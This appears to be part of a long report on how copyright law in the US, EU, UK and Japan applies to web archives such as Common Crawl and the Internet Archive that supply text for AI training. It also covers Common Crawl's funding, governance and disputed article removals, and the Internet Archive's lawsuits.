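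*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), from the same appeals court, is less favourable to the archive. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts around the clock, made them searchable, and let paying clients watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox did not challenge the search function on appeal. The court held that delivering the clips was not fair use, because TVEyes was selling access to Fox's programmes without paying Fox. The newspaper could therefore argue that even if the archive may copy its articles, it may not share them for AI training.

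Supplying verbatim copies is sometimes fair use, however. In April 2026 the Third Circuit found that UpCodes, a website that publishes building codes, was likely to succeed with a fair use defence for copyrighted standards that had become part of the law. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that the standards body had failed to prove that the site took its market. An archive would need to persuade a court that analysing the web is a comparably distinct purpose. It could reasonably argue that hardly anyone downloads 100,000 compressed files to read the news.

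On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability for copyright infringement in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because it kept serving customers who shared songs illegally. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough. The copyright owner can show intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

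All the justices agreed on the outcome, but Justice Sotomayor wrote separately to argue that other forms of secondary liability should survive, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). Film studios and the image-generation company Midjourney are already arguing over what the ruling means for AI companies, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports.

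*Cox* helps a general-purpose archive a good deal. Researchers use Common Crawl to study hate speech and dead links, among other things, so its files have plenty of lawful uses even if some training turns out to be illegal. An archive that assembled a package of news articles specifically for AI companies would be more exposed. But the ruling does not protect any archive against a claim of direct infringement. Cox carried other people's files over its network, while Common Crawl chose the pages, copied them and offered the copies for download.

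Two lawsuits against Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine, may show how courts treat a company accused of dealing in scraped content. The New York Times sued on 2 November 2026, and the publishers of the New York Daily News, Chicago Tribune and Orlando Sentinel filed a similar suit hours later. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* sums up the accusation in its title. The regional papers' complaint also calls Brave a "fence", meaning someone who receives and sells stolen goods.

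Brave's crawler copies pages into an index of more than 30 billion pages. Brave sells access to the index for $5 per 1,000 searches (Novaknown, *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies*, 2026). Both complaints against Brave name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers (Stanciuc, *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*, 2026), but none of these companies is a defendant (Bot Mutiny, *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel*, 2026). Brave responds that it does what every search engine does.

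Common Crawl looks better than Brave because it is a nonprofit, charges nothing, and publishes its crawler's name so that sites can block it. The publishers say that Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name, and they accuse it of getting round paywalls. But Common Crawl gives away entire files of captured pages, while Brave sells answers to searches. If the court finds that supplying text to AI developers is unfair even when a search engine does it, archives will have to show that their nonprofit purpose makes their own supply fair. An archive that gives away its files in bulk may not be able to use Brave's defence if Brave wins because it resembles a search engine.

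The regional papers have claimed direct as well as secondary infringement, so *Cox* cannot defeat their whole case. Brave's marketing may also hurt it on the secondary claims. Stanciuc quotes Brave advertising its service for use "in training and grounding" large language models, which a publisher could cite as evidence that Brave designed the service for AI companies. The publisher would still have to show that those companies acted illegally.

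### The European Union's exceptions for mining

EU law has no general fair use rule, so an unlicensed copy needs a specific exception. The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text or other data. Both require lawful access to the work, which includes access to a page open to every visitor.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions make copies for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out. A research organisation can be a university, an institute or another body whose main goal is research, or education that includes research. It must be nonprofit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.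 Heritage institutions include archives and publicly accessible libraries and museums, so a national library can make copies for research. Legal deposit laws give such libraries further powers.

Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works for any purpose and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. But a rights holder can opt out by expressly reserving the right to mine the work, and for material on the web, the reservation should be machine-readable.

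*Kneschke v. LAION* is the closest European case to an archive that supplies AI developers. LAION, a German nonprofit, used Common Crawl to find the web addresses of billions of images and published a dataset that paired each address with a description of the image. It downloaded the images to check automatically whether they matched their descriptions. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued over the download of one of his photographs, which a stock agency had put online.

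The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024, relying on the research exception. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) notes that the ruling was about building a dataset, not training a model. Hamburg's higher court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025 and accepted both exceptions, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. The case is now pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*.

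The two courts disagreed most about the opt-out. The stock agency's site had a notice in ordinary language that prohibited automated programs from scraping or downloading. The lower court was inclined to accept this notice as a valid opt-out, and the directive's preamble lists a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable ways to opt out. The higher court rejected it because Kneschke had not proved that software that could reliably read such a notice was widely available in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture.

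The court judged the notice by the technology of the time, so the same notice might well count today, now that language models can read a site's terms. It also divided the burden of proof. A developer has to show that there was no opt-out, but if there was one, the rights holder has to show that machines could read it. Kneschke could rely on the agency's notice even though he hadn't written it, which suggests that a journalist could rely on a newspaper's.

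An archive in Hamburg that crawls the article today could therefore copy it under Article 4 if the newspaper has not opted out. If the newspaper has opted out, the archive must rely on Article 3, the research exception. Common Crawl might find it harder to qualify than LAION did. The higher court treated LAION's work as research because LAION built its dataset with a new filtering method, whereas Common Crawl deliberately leaves filtering to others. A university or a national library would have a stronger claim to that exception.

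LAION's victory does little to support sharing text, because LAION published links and descriptions, while Common Crawl publishes the text itself. Articles 3 and 4 allow copying, but neither gives an archive the right to offer its copies to the public. German law lets a research body share copies with a limited group for joint research, or with individuals who check the quality of the research. This permission is much narrower than a free public download would require. The Hamburg court also reasoned that a dataset made for internal analysis does not compete with a photographer's sales of pictures. That reasoning would be harder to apply to an open collection of complete newspaper articles.

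### Whether those exceptions cover training

A European developer who downloads the article makes a new copy and needs its own copyright exception. Hamburg's higher court thought Article 4 extends to generative AI, partly because the EU's AI Act assumes that it does. But Rosati argues in *The future of the movie industry in the wake of generative AI* that no exception in EU or UK law covers the whole training process, and that developers will need licences unless new legislation is passed.

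Part of the disagreement is about text that stays in the model. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and held that the mining exception did not apply because keeping text in a model does not serve further mining. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court distinguished the LAION case. The two rulings are compatible if Article 4 covers the analysis of text but not its permanent storage in a model. A developer could then safely train on an article that left no recoverable trace in the model, but could be liable if the model memorised a news agency story that appeared on forty sites.

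The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has its first chance to settle this in *Like Company v. Google*. According to REVERA, the dispute began when a user asked Google's chatbot to summarise an article from a Hungarian news site. The publisher sued, and in April 2025 a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether a model's training and output infringe copyright. Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case* lists Article 4 among the provisions the Hungarian court wants interpreted. Verfassungsblog (2025) predicts that the answer will decide the future of advanced AI training in the EU.

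At the hearing in March 2026, one judge pressed Google on whether its models might memorise text. Hong reported for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer conceded nobody could rule this out completely, but said there was no evidence of it in this case. The next step was an opinion from the court's Advocate General, which advises the judges but does not bind them. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* dates the opinion 3 November 2026, two months later than planned. The judgment normally follows some months after the opinion.

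The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a hasty decision could leave Europe buying AI as a service from foreign multinationals under licence, without getting creators a fairer share of the money. This worry is reasonable for archives too, because most small developers who depend on free archives cannot afford the newspaper licences that large companies can buy.

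### The United Kingdom, and the contrast with Japan

British law has only a narrow mining exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Someone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis, but solely for non-commercial research. A contract cannot take this right away. Under the same section, giving the copy to anyone else infringes copyright unless the owner has authorised it.

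A British archive could therefore copy the article for its own non-commercial research, but it could not pass that copy to a developer, or even to another university, without the newspaper's permission. Collecting pages in case somebody wants to analyse them later is also hard to describe as research. Section 29A would not cover a company that copied the article in Britain to train a commercial model.

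An AI developer could instead train its model in another country. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, but during the trial it dropped its main claim, about training, because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model did not store the photographs. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

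That reasoning doesn't help an archive, because a WARC file contains a copy of the article even if a model doesn't. British law currently restricts supplying the text in Britain more than training on it abroad and selling the resulting model to British customers.

In December 2024 the government proposed a wider exception that would have let companies mine works unless the owner opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the government said it no longer had a preferred option, which left section 29A unchanged.

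Japan's law is much more permissive. Since 2019, article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone, including a company, use a work for data analysis, provided that the purpose is not to enjoy what the work expresses and that the use does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The rule covers use "in any way" that is necessary, so it can include giving a dataset to others for analysis. Owners have no general right to opt out. A Japanese archive that supplied the newspaper's article to a developer purely for training could cite article 30-4 in its defence, though it could still lose if, for example, the newspaper was already selling a database for that purpose.

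### Does a nonprofit keep its exemption when companies use its files?

Common Crawl collects pages on a nonprofit basis, and some of the richest companies in the world have trained models on them. Publishers see this as a way to get around copyright law. The Hamburg appeal ruling is the fullest court decision on the question so far, and it favours the nonprofit.

Kneschke argued that LAION was commercial because companies used its dataset and had helped pay for it. The court replied that an open dataset is available to everyone, including companies. Donations did not make LAION commercial either. Companies had given it computing power, and one had paid $5,000 for access to data, but the court saw no sign that they controlled its research. Some of LAION's members worked for Google or Stability AI, but this did not matter as long as they were not directing the nonprofit on their employers'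 behalf.

There is a good practical reason for this view. If a research body could lose its exemption because strangers used its data commercially, it could not safely publish a dataset, since it cannot know who will download it. Universities and small firms would then lose their main source of text, while large companies with their own crawlers would be little affected.

The publishers' best reply is that sharing the text with companies would undermine the opt-out in the EU directive. Article 3 gives rights holders no opt-out because it is meant for research, while Article 4 gives them one because it also covers business. If a research body may ignore a newspaper's opt-out, copy the article and give it to a company, the company gets text that the newspaper refused to let it take, and the opt-out protects very little. Checking only whether the company formally controls the archive would miss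 this problem, because the company can get everything it wants without control.

The nonprofit's exemption does not cover a company that downloads the article. The company makes a copy for its own purposes, so it must rely on Article 4, which lets rightsholders opt out. The company can therefore break the law even when the nonprofit complies with it. This seems the better reading of the directive, and it answers the objection in theory.

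An opt-out is hard for a newspaper to enforce in practice. The largest developers keep their training data secret, so the newspaper may never learn who copied its article. A page archived in 2019 also won't include an opt-out that the newspaper added in 2023, so a developer who wanted to respect it would have to check the live site for every page.

American law reaches a similar position through the fair use factors. A nonprofit purpose favours the archive under the first factor, but a court can still consider how supplying the text affects the newspaper's market under the fourth. No American appeals court has decided a case about a nonprofit that passes web text to AI companies in bulk. The ROSS case might have raised a related point, since a contractor did the copying, but ROSS accepted responsibility for the contractor's work, so the court did not have to consider a supplier's liability.

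An archive that wants to be safe under all of these laws would treat collecting text separately from sharing it. It could collect widely under a research or preservation exception, let outsiders analyse the text on the archive's computers, and share full text only where it has a licence or a clear legal basis. This would be slower and more expensive than Common Crawl's open downloads, and would burden small developers most.

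The table shows how the law as of early December 2026 applies to the newspaper's article, assuming that each act takes place in the country or region named.

| Act | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The archive copies the article | Probably fair use for search, research or preservation | Allowed for research by a research or heritage body; allowed for others unless the newspaper has opted out | Allowed for the archive's own non-commercial research |
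| The archive supplies the text to a developer | Unsettled; *Cox* limits secondary liability but not direct liability | Neither mining exception covers an open download of the full text | Infringes if the copy relies on the research exception, unless the newspaper agrees |
| The developer trains a commercial model | Fair use in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, not in ROSS; news cases pending | Allowed without an opt-out, on Hamburg's reading; memorised text is a risk, and the Court of Justice has yet to rule | No mining exception applies; training abroad falls outside UK law |

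## Who pays for Common Crawl, who controls it, and can publishers leave it?

The Common Crawl Foundation, a small charity in Beverly Hills, decides what Common Crawl shares and with whom. News publishers have been pressing it since 2023 to delete their old articles. Publishers can keep new pages out of the archive, but none has yet been able to show that its old pages are gone.

### Who runs the foundation

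Gil Elbaz, the founder, chairs the board. The organisation around him has changed quickly. The Common Crawl Foundation's tax filing for 2023, *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, lists Elbaz, Nova Spivack and Carl Malamud as unpaid board members who each gave about two hours a week. The foundation had no employees that year and paid a contractor in Germany $130,517 to develop software.

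The 2024 return, republished by the website Siviq, no longer lists Spivack or Malamud. It lists only two people without a salary: Elbaz, who works two hours a week, and Eva Ho, a director who works one. Three officers are now paid: Rich Skrenta, executive director since 2023 ($179,211), a chief technology officer ($173,283) and a part-time finance chief ($34,075). Common Crawl reports about 18 staff for 2026, many of whom may be contractors, since the foundation spent slightly more on consulting than on salaries in 2024.

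Amazon has hosted the archive since 2012 under a programme that sponsors open data, so web hosting cost the foundation only $68,728 in 2024.

US tax law classifies the foundation as a private operating foundation, a charity that depends on a few donors and spends its money on its own work instead of making grants. The IRS and California's attorney general oversee it. The IRS can withdraw its tax exemption, and the attorney general, who receives its returns, can investigate it. Cause IQ's *Commoncrawl Foundation* lists the foundation's state charity registration as current in January 2025.

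Everyone else has much less power. Under American charity law, generally only the attorney general and a charity's own directors can enforce the charity's purpose. A researcher who depends on the crawls or a newspaper whose articles are in them usually can't sue the foundation for neglecting its mission, though the newspaper can sue over its own rights, such as copyright.

The foundation's mission is also so broad that it would be hard to breach. In its tax returns, the foundation promises a repository "universally accessible and analyzable by everyone". Supplying AI companies fits that promise, arguably better than the ban on AI training that publishers want.

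### Where the money comes from

| Year | Income | Spending | From Elbaz's foundation | From OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $75,014 | $128,538 | $75,000 | None known |
| 2021 | About $330,000 | About $151,000 | $330,000 | None known |
| 2022 | $451,447 | $170,140 | $450,000 | None known |
| 2023 | $1,297,813 | $600,149 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2024 | $1,467,641 | $1,326,638 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

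Most of these figures come from the two returns and from Grantable, a fundraising service that compiles tax filings. Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation* gives the Elbaz grants for earlier years. The 2021 income and spending are estimates based on that year's grant and the foundation's assets before and after.

Until 2022, Elbaz's family foundation paid for nearly everything. OpenAI and Anthropic then each gave $250,000 in 2023 and again in 2024, together matching the foundation's donation in both years. The foundation is still the largest single donor, but it supplied only 39% of income in 2023 and 34% in 2024.

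The foundation's spending grew almost eightfold in two years. At the end of 2024, it had $1.47 million in cash, enough for about 13 months. That is little for an organisation that so many copyright holders could sue. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, so losing a case over ten articles could cost $1.5 million, more than all the cash it had.

Both sides of the dispute with publishers have made claims about this money. Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, described the AI companies' gifts as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". On any ordinary reading, this is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic's $500,000 equalled 83% of the foundation's spending in 2023 and 38% in 2024, or 41% that year with the smaller gifts from Microsoft and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

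Skrenta may have been counting the free hosting as one of the foundation's needs. He told a reporter that Common Crawl costs "millions of dollars" to run, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, but no return shows spending on that scale. The archive holds more than 10 petabytes. Storing it would cost around $2.5 million a year at a typical commercial price of two cents per gigabyte a month. With that cost included, the two companies' gifts would cover only about 13% of the 2024 total. But Amazon, which provides the storage, also trains AI models on Common Crawl. If the hosting counts as a need, it should also count as a gift from an AI developer, and AI developers would then have covered nearly four-fifths of the total.

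The publishers' figure comes from News/Media Alliance's *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), an open letter from a trade body for news and magazine publishers. It attributes over 60% of the 2024 donations to donors "directly or closely affiliated" with leading generative AI companies or data brokers, and puts at least 8 of the 13 donors in that group. The Alliance names only three of them: OpenAI, Anthropic and the Schmidt Foundation. The total depends on who else counts:

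| Donors counted | Total in 2024 | Share of donations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $500,000 | 34% |
| Also Microsoft and Hugging Face | $545,000 | 37% |
| Also Skye Global AI, Anaconda and Constellation Network | $620,000 | 42% |
| Also the Schmidt Foundation | $870,000 | 59% |
| Also "Computer Communications" | $905,000 | 62% |

The eight most likely donors together account for just under 60%. The total passes 60% only with a ninth, such as the donor listed as "Computer Communications", which appears to be a technology trade association in Washington.

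The Schmidt Foundation's $250,000 matters far more, because without it the Alliance's figure falls well below half. The Alliance links the gift to "the Google founder", presumably Eric Schmidt, who was Google's chief executive but not a founder. Schmidt does have a link to AI as an early investor in Anthropic, but a philanthropist's foundation is not an AI company. It would be fairer to say that leading AI companies gave a little over a third of the money in 2024.

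The filings do not show whether these gifts bought any influence. Skrenta denies that any donor has control over what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes. The rules for private foundations also forbid giving a large donor better terms than the public gets. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly need better terms, because the public already gets the whole archive free. But their gifts give the foundation a reason to avoid upsetting them, and a ban on AI training would put about a third of its income at risk.

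### What users agree to

Common Crawl charges no fee, but its terms of use require users to cover the foundation's losses if somebody sues. As the News/Media Alliance quotes the terms, this indemnity covers "developing, training, or deploying AI Systems" with the crawled pages, infringement of other people's copyright, and whatever the AI system's own users do with it.

If a start-up trains a chatbot on the regional newspaper's 2019 article and the newspaper sues Common Crawl over it, the terms of use require the start-up to reimburse the foundation for its losses. The foundation can recover only what the start-up can afford to pay. The newspaper never agreed to these terms, so it can still sue whomever it likes.

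The indemnity clause shows that the foundation foresaw AI training and chose to pass on the risk instead of forbidding it. The Alliance reads the clause as a tacit admission that training on the archive is unlawful. That reading goes too far, because organisations ask for indemnities whenever a lawsuit is possible, and American judges still disagree about training.

The copyright clause also treats the pages as other people's property. Common Crawl can give a developer a copy of an article but not permission to use it. The Alliance wants the foundation to say so prominently on its website.

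Baack, who wrote the Mozilla study of Common Crawl, suggested a milder rule requiring anyone who uses the data to credit it. Publishers could then trace where their articles had gone. PPC Land reports that Skrenta rejected the idea, telling The Atlantic that "we can't police that whole thing" and comparing the foundation to "a bunch of dusty bookshelves". In his view, those who use the data are responsible for respecting owners' wishes.

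The foundation does more than store web pages for others to use, though. Its developers have co-written papers on preparing training data and shown AI developers at conferences how to use the crawls. It also hosts a training set made for Nvidia. Publishers would probably cite this work as evidence of the intent that the *Cox* ruling requires.

### The dispute over removal

In July 2023, The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles from the archive. The newspaper later counted at least 16 million records from its sites there. In November 2023, a spokesman said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied.

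The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, made a similar request in July 2024. In December, Common Crawl's lawyer replied that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed" from the archive. Other publishers heard that removal was 50% complete, then 70%, then 80%.

On 4 November 2025, The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner that cast doubt on these assurances. He found large numbers of articles from The New York Times and the Danish publishers still in the files. He also found no sign in the storage system's modification dates that anyone had altered an existing content file since 2016.

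Reisner also tested the search page on Common Crawl's website, the only way for non-programmers to look inside the archive. The page returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contain the newspaper's articles. It gave the same false result for more than 1,000 other domains in several crawls. At least one publisher had used the page to check on its articles and concluded they were gone.

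Reisner's other main finding was that the archive contains millions of articles from subscription publications. Many news sites send the complete article to every visitor's browser, along with paywall code that hides the text from anyone without a subscription. CCBot saves what the server sends and never runs the code, so it stores the whole article.

Skrenta replied the same day that CCBot does not log in to sites or go "behind paywalls". That is accurate, since the crawler takes only what a site sends to any visitor, but the publishers' complaint is accurate too, because this can include the full text of articles that readers are supposed to pay for. A publisher could keep articles from the crawler by sending the full text only after a subscriber logs in.

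Skrenta conceded that the foundation can't edit its WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them "inaccessible through our public tools and indices". He added that nobody at Common Crawl had ever claimed that removal was instantaneous or complete.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the lawyer's letter. If the foundation doesn't edit its files, it could not have removed half of the Danish articles from them. Perhaps the percentages referred to entries in the index, but Skrenta did not tell Reisner where they came from. He also attributed the "no captures" results to the way Common Crawl generates its indexes, which he said includes hiding pages whose owners have complained.

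Common Crawl launched an opt-out registry in 2025, a public list of owners who don't want it to crawl their sites. The News/Media Alliance objected on 29 April 2026 that the link to the registry was one of 27 at the foot of the home page, and that the registry included no instruction to users to leave the listed publishers' articles alone. Some of the Alliance's members had waited more than two and a half years for a response to their removal requests. The Alliance asked the foundation to delete articles promptly on request and to prohibit AI training in its terms. It pointed out that the foundation already reserves the right in those terms to remove any content "at any time and for any reason".

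Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, opted out through the letter. Many of the sites on the Alliance's list belong to small local papers. According to PPC Land (2026), a French press association made a similar removal request before the letter.

The Alliance also asked how often CCBot checks a site's robots.txt, since Common Crawl had promised only to do so "periodically". A crawler using an old copy of the file could keep collecting pages after a publisher has blocked it. Under the robots.txt standard, crawlers should not rely on a copy for more than 24 hours.

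Digital Content Next, which represents many large American online publishers, went further in June. Its lawyer told Common Crawl to stop collecting, keeping and sharing its members' protected content, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026). The lawyer also accused the foundation of confirming some removals and later saying that cost and technical difficulty had prevented them, and warned that its confirmations might amount to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation.

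This accusation could be more dangerous to Common Crawl than a copyright claim. Even if a court found the copying to be fair use, that would not excuse telling a publisher that its articles were gone when they weren't. The publisher would still have to prove that it relied on the assurance and was harmed as a result, for instance by delaying a lawsuit.

### What has happened since

Tobitt reports that by 9 June the registry had grown to include more than 900 news websites under the Alliance's entry, so the foundation did act on the request to add them. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter from Digital Content Next. In *Q2 2026 Update*, dated 7 June, Skrenta (2026) told users that the foundation was still refining the registry and was helping to write a technical standard for owners' preferences about AI, but he did not mention deleting anything.

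Common Crawl continued to run crawls through November. Its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl from 2 to 18 June that collected 2.10 billion pages, 479 million of them at addresses new to the archive. These totals don't show whether CCBot respected the new registry entries.

As of early December, there is no public sign that Common Crawl has deleted the disputed articles or that either trade body has sued. In November, The New York Times sued the search company Brave, rather than Common Crawl, over the supply of scraped articles.

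### Why deletion is difficult

Skrenta told The Atlantic that nobody can delete anything from a WARC file. He is right about archival practice, because archivists don't change these files after writing them, so that others can trust them. The foundation can technically replace any file it stores, but doing so is awkward and expensive.

A WARC file stores captures one after another, each compressed separately. The index locates each capture by its file name, starting position and length. If someone cuts out the newspaper's article, everything after it shifts toward the start of the file, and the index points to the wrong places. The archive can avoid this by replacing the article with filler of exactly the same length.

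Amazon's storage service also makes removal harder because it can only replace whole files, not edit part of one. In the November 2026 crawl, a WARC file is about 0.9 gibibytes and an average capture takes up 44 kilobytes. If the newspaper had 1,000 articles in that crawl, each in a different file, Common Crawl would have to rewrite about 900 gibibytes to remove 44 megabytes. It would have to repeat this for every earlier crawl that contains the newspaper. The extracted text and the metadata, which can include the page's title and links, are stored in separate sets of files.

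Hiding a page in the index is much easier, but developers who download the files in bulk still receive the page because they don't need the index. Hiding it mainly affects people looking for particular pages, such as researchers, reporters and publishers checking whether their own work is gone.

Deletion also doesn't remove copies that other people already hold. Google's C4, FineWeb, DCLM and more than 50 other training sets contain text from the crawls, and users have downloaded such sets tens of millions of times. Deleting the 2019 article from Common Crawl would stop the next developer from getting it there, but a developer who downloaded it in 2020 could still use that copy.

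### What a workable procedure would need

The foundation would first have to check who is asking. The current owner of a web address may have bought it last year and have no rights to what was published there in 2019. A freelance journalist may own an article that a newspaper published. The foundation should also refuse some requests or offer a compromise, because a company or politician could use the same procedure to erase an embarrassing statement. In such cases, the archive could withdraw the page from public download and keep a sealed copy for courts and historians.

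It would then have to tell the newspaper whether "removed" means hiding a page from search, withdrawing it from download or destroying every copy. Much of the present dispute comes from using one word for all three. The search page should report that a capture existed and that the archive withdrew it on request, because "No captures" is false.

Common Crawl could avoid wasteful rewriting by processing removal requests in batches, perhaps twice a year. It would then rewrite each affected file only once per batch, however many publishers have pages in it. It could replace each article with a short notice giving the address, the date of capture and the date of removal. A public log of changed files, with new checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents), would let researchers tell an authorised deletion from tampering. The value of a dated capture as evidence depends on people being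 able to tell the two apart.

The newspaper also needs a way to confirm the deletion without relying on the search page. Before deleting anything, the archive could give the newspaper a list of its captures, with the file name and position of each. Afterwards, the newspaper or an independent auditor could download those parts of the files to check that the captures are gone. Publishing the same list in machine-readable form would let the maintainers of C4 and similar collections remove the article too. Common Crawl could make such removal a condition of future downloads, but it would have trouble enforcing the condition and could not impose it on people who already have the files.

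All this would need funding. The foundation had $141,003 left over in 2024, and Digital Content Next's letter suggests that the foundation has already cited cost as a reason for not finishing removals. AI developers are the obvious source of more money, but if they paid for deletions, publishers would have even less reason to trust the foundation's claims about what it had deleted.

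## Where does the Internet Archive stand in law, money and access?

The Internet Archive has more than three times as many captures as Common Crawl, but it supplies them one page at a time. It has lost one large copyright case over books and settled another over records, but neither case was about web pages. Since 2025, news publishers have been blocking its crawlers because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive.

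### A charity that acts as a library

Brewster Kahle founded the Archive in California in 1996 and still chairs its board. The Archive is a public charity under US tax law, a status for organisations with broad public support, while Common Crawl is a private foundation. ProPublica's *Internet Archive*, a record of the Archive's tax filings, shows that it was still filing as a private foundation in 2015.

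The Internet Archive's board has four voting members, and nobody outside the board can elect them. According to Siviq's *Internet Archive*, the Archive reported to the IRS for 2024 that it had no written conflict-of-interest policy. The public therefore has little more say over the Wayback Machine than over Common Crawl, and California's attorney general is the main outside check on both.

On 24 July 2025, the Archive became a federal depository library, according to Surf Wiki. More than a thousand American libraries have this status. The Government Publishing Office gives them federal publications for free, and in return they must let the public use these for free. The Archive could already copy most such documents, because works of the federal government have no copyright in the United States. The designation does not give it the right to copy a newspaper's website, the power to make a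 publisher hand anything over, or a defence if the publisher sues.

Section 108 of American copyright law makes an exception for libraries, with or without depository status, but Congress wrote it mainly for physical collections. For example, a library may make up to three copies to replace a lost or damaged book, and may not offer a digital copy outside its premises. A website that anyone can open at home does not fit these rules, so the Wayback Machine depends on fair use.

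No court has decided whether the Wayback Machine as a whole is lawful. Suzanne Shell, a website owner in Colorado, accused the Archive of copying her site without permission. In 2007 a federal judge dismissed her claims of theft and racketeering, and the two sides settled before the court ruled on copyright. Courts often accept Wayback captures as evidence, but they judge whether a capture is authentic, not whether the Archive had the right to make it.

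The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers the law settled in the Archive's favour. In Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026), EFF's Joe Mullin argues that the Archive can legally copy web pages for the same reason Google could copy books for its search engine. I think EFF is too confident. The Wayback Machine shows readers whole pages, whereas Google showed them snippets, and the court that approved Google's snippets has since ruled against the Archive for supplying whole books.

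### *Hachette v. Internet Archive*

The Archive scanned printed books and lent the scans over the internet. It relied on a theory called controlled digital lending, which holds that a library that owns one printed copy may lend one scan at a time, as long as nobody is using the printed copy. When the pandemic closed libraries, the Archive dropped this limit and let any number of people borrow the same scan at once. This "National Emergency Library" ran from 24 March to June 2020, according to PC Gamer's *The Internet Archive has lost the appeal for its landmark copyright case*.

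Four publishers, led by Hachette, sued the Archive that June over 127 books. The emergency library provoked the lawsuit, but the publishers also challenged the Archive's ordinary one-to-one lending. The trial judge found the Archive liable in March 2023. The Second Circuit upheld the result on 4 September 2024, ruling on the one-to-one lending rather than the emergency library.

The appeals court agreed with the Archive that its lending was non-commercial, but the rest of its analysis favoured the publishers. People borrowed the scans to read them, the same purpose the original books serve, so the use was not transformative. The works were original, and the Archive had copied them in full. A free scan could also replace an e-book licence, which the publishers sold to libraries. The Archive's experts argued that its lending had not reduced sales, but the court found their evidence unconvincing.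 Owning the printed books did not help the Archive, because the right to lend a book does not include the right to copy it and lend the copy.

The Archive did not appeal to the Supreme Court. A permanent injunction now stops it from offering unauthorised copies of the four publishers' books, according to the Association of American Publishers. The Bookseller's *Publishers and Internet Archive submit proposed judgement* describes a side letter that offers the same terms to the association's other members. In return, the association promised not to fund another lawsuit over the Archive's lending in the previous three years.

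The ruling did not deal with web pages, but a publisher could use much of its reasoning against the Wayback Machine. If the regional newspaper sells access to its back issues, it could argue that a free capture of its 2019 article replaces a sale, just as a free scan replaces an e-book licence. The Archive would have a better answer if the newspaper had closed and nobody still sold the article, because there would be no market to harm. The Archive could also argue that many people open a capture for a different purpose from the original readers, such as checking whether the text has changed. So the Wayback Machine's legal position is probably strongest for pages that have disappeared and weakest for publications with a paid archive.

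### The record labels' lawsuit

The Archive's Great 78 Project digitises 78 rpm records, the brittle discs people bought until the 1950s, and lets anyone listen to them for free. Universal, Sony and Concord sued over it in August 2023. They claimed $621 million, based on the legal maximum of $150,000 per work for about 4,140 recordings. They later added more recordings, which raised the total to $700 million, according to Aggregoctt's *Internet Archive’s big battle with music publishers ends in settlement*. That is 26 times the Archive's income in 2024.

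The Internet Archive and the major labels settled their lawsuit in September 2025. Briefly's *Internet Archive Settles $621 Million Lawsuit with Major Labels* quotes the Archive's announcement of a "confidential resolution of all claims". The settlement set no precedent, so nobody knows whether a court would have ruled that the project was fair use.

### What the lawsuits cost

Neither payment amount is public. The publishers' association said only that the Archive's payment would "substantially" cover their legal costs, according to Publishers Weekly's *Internet Archive Copyright Case Ends Without Supreme Court Review* (2024).

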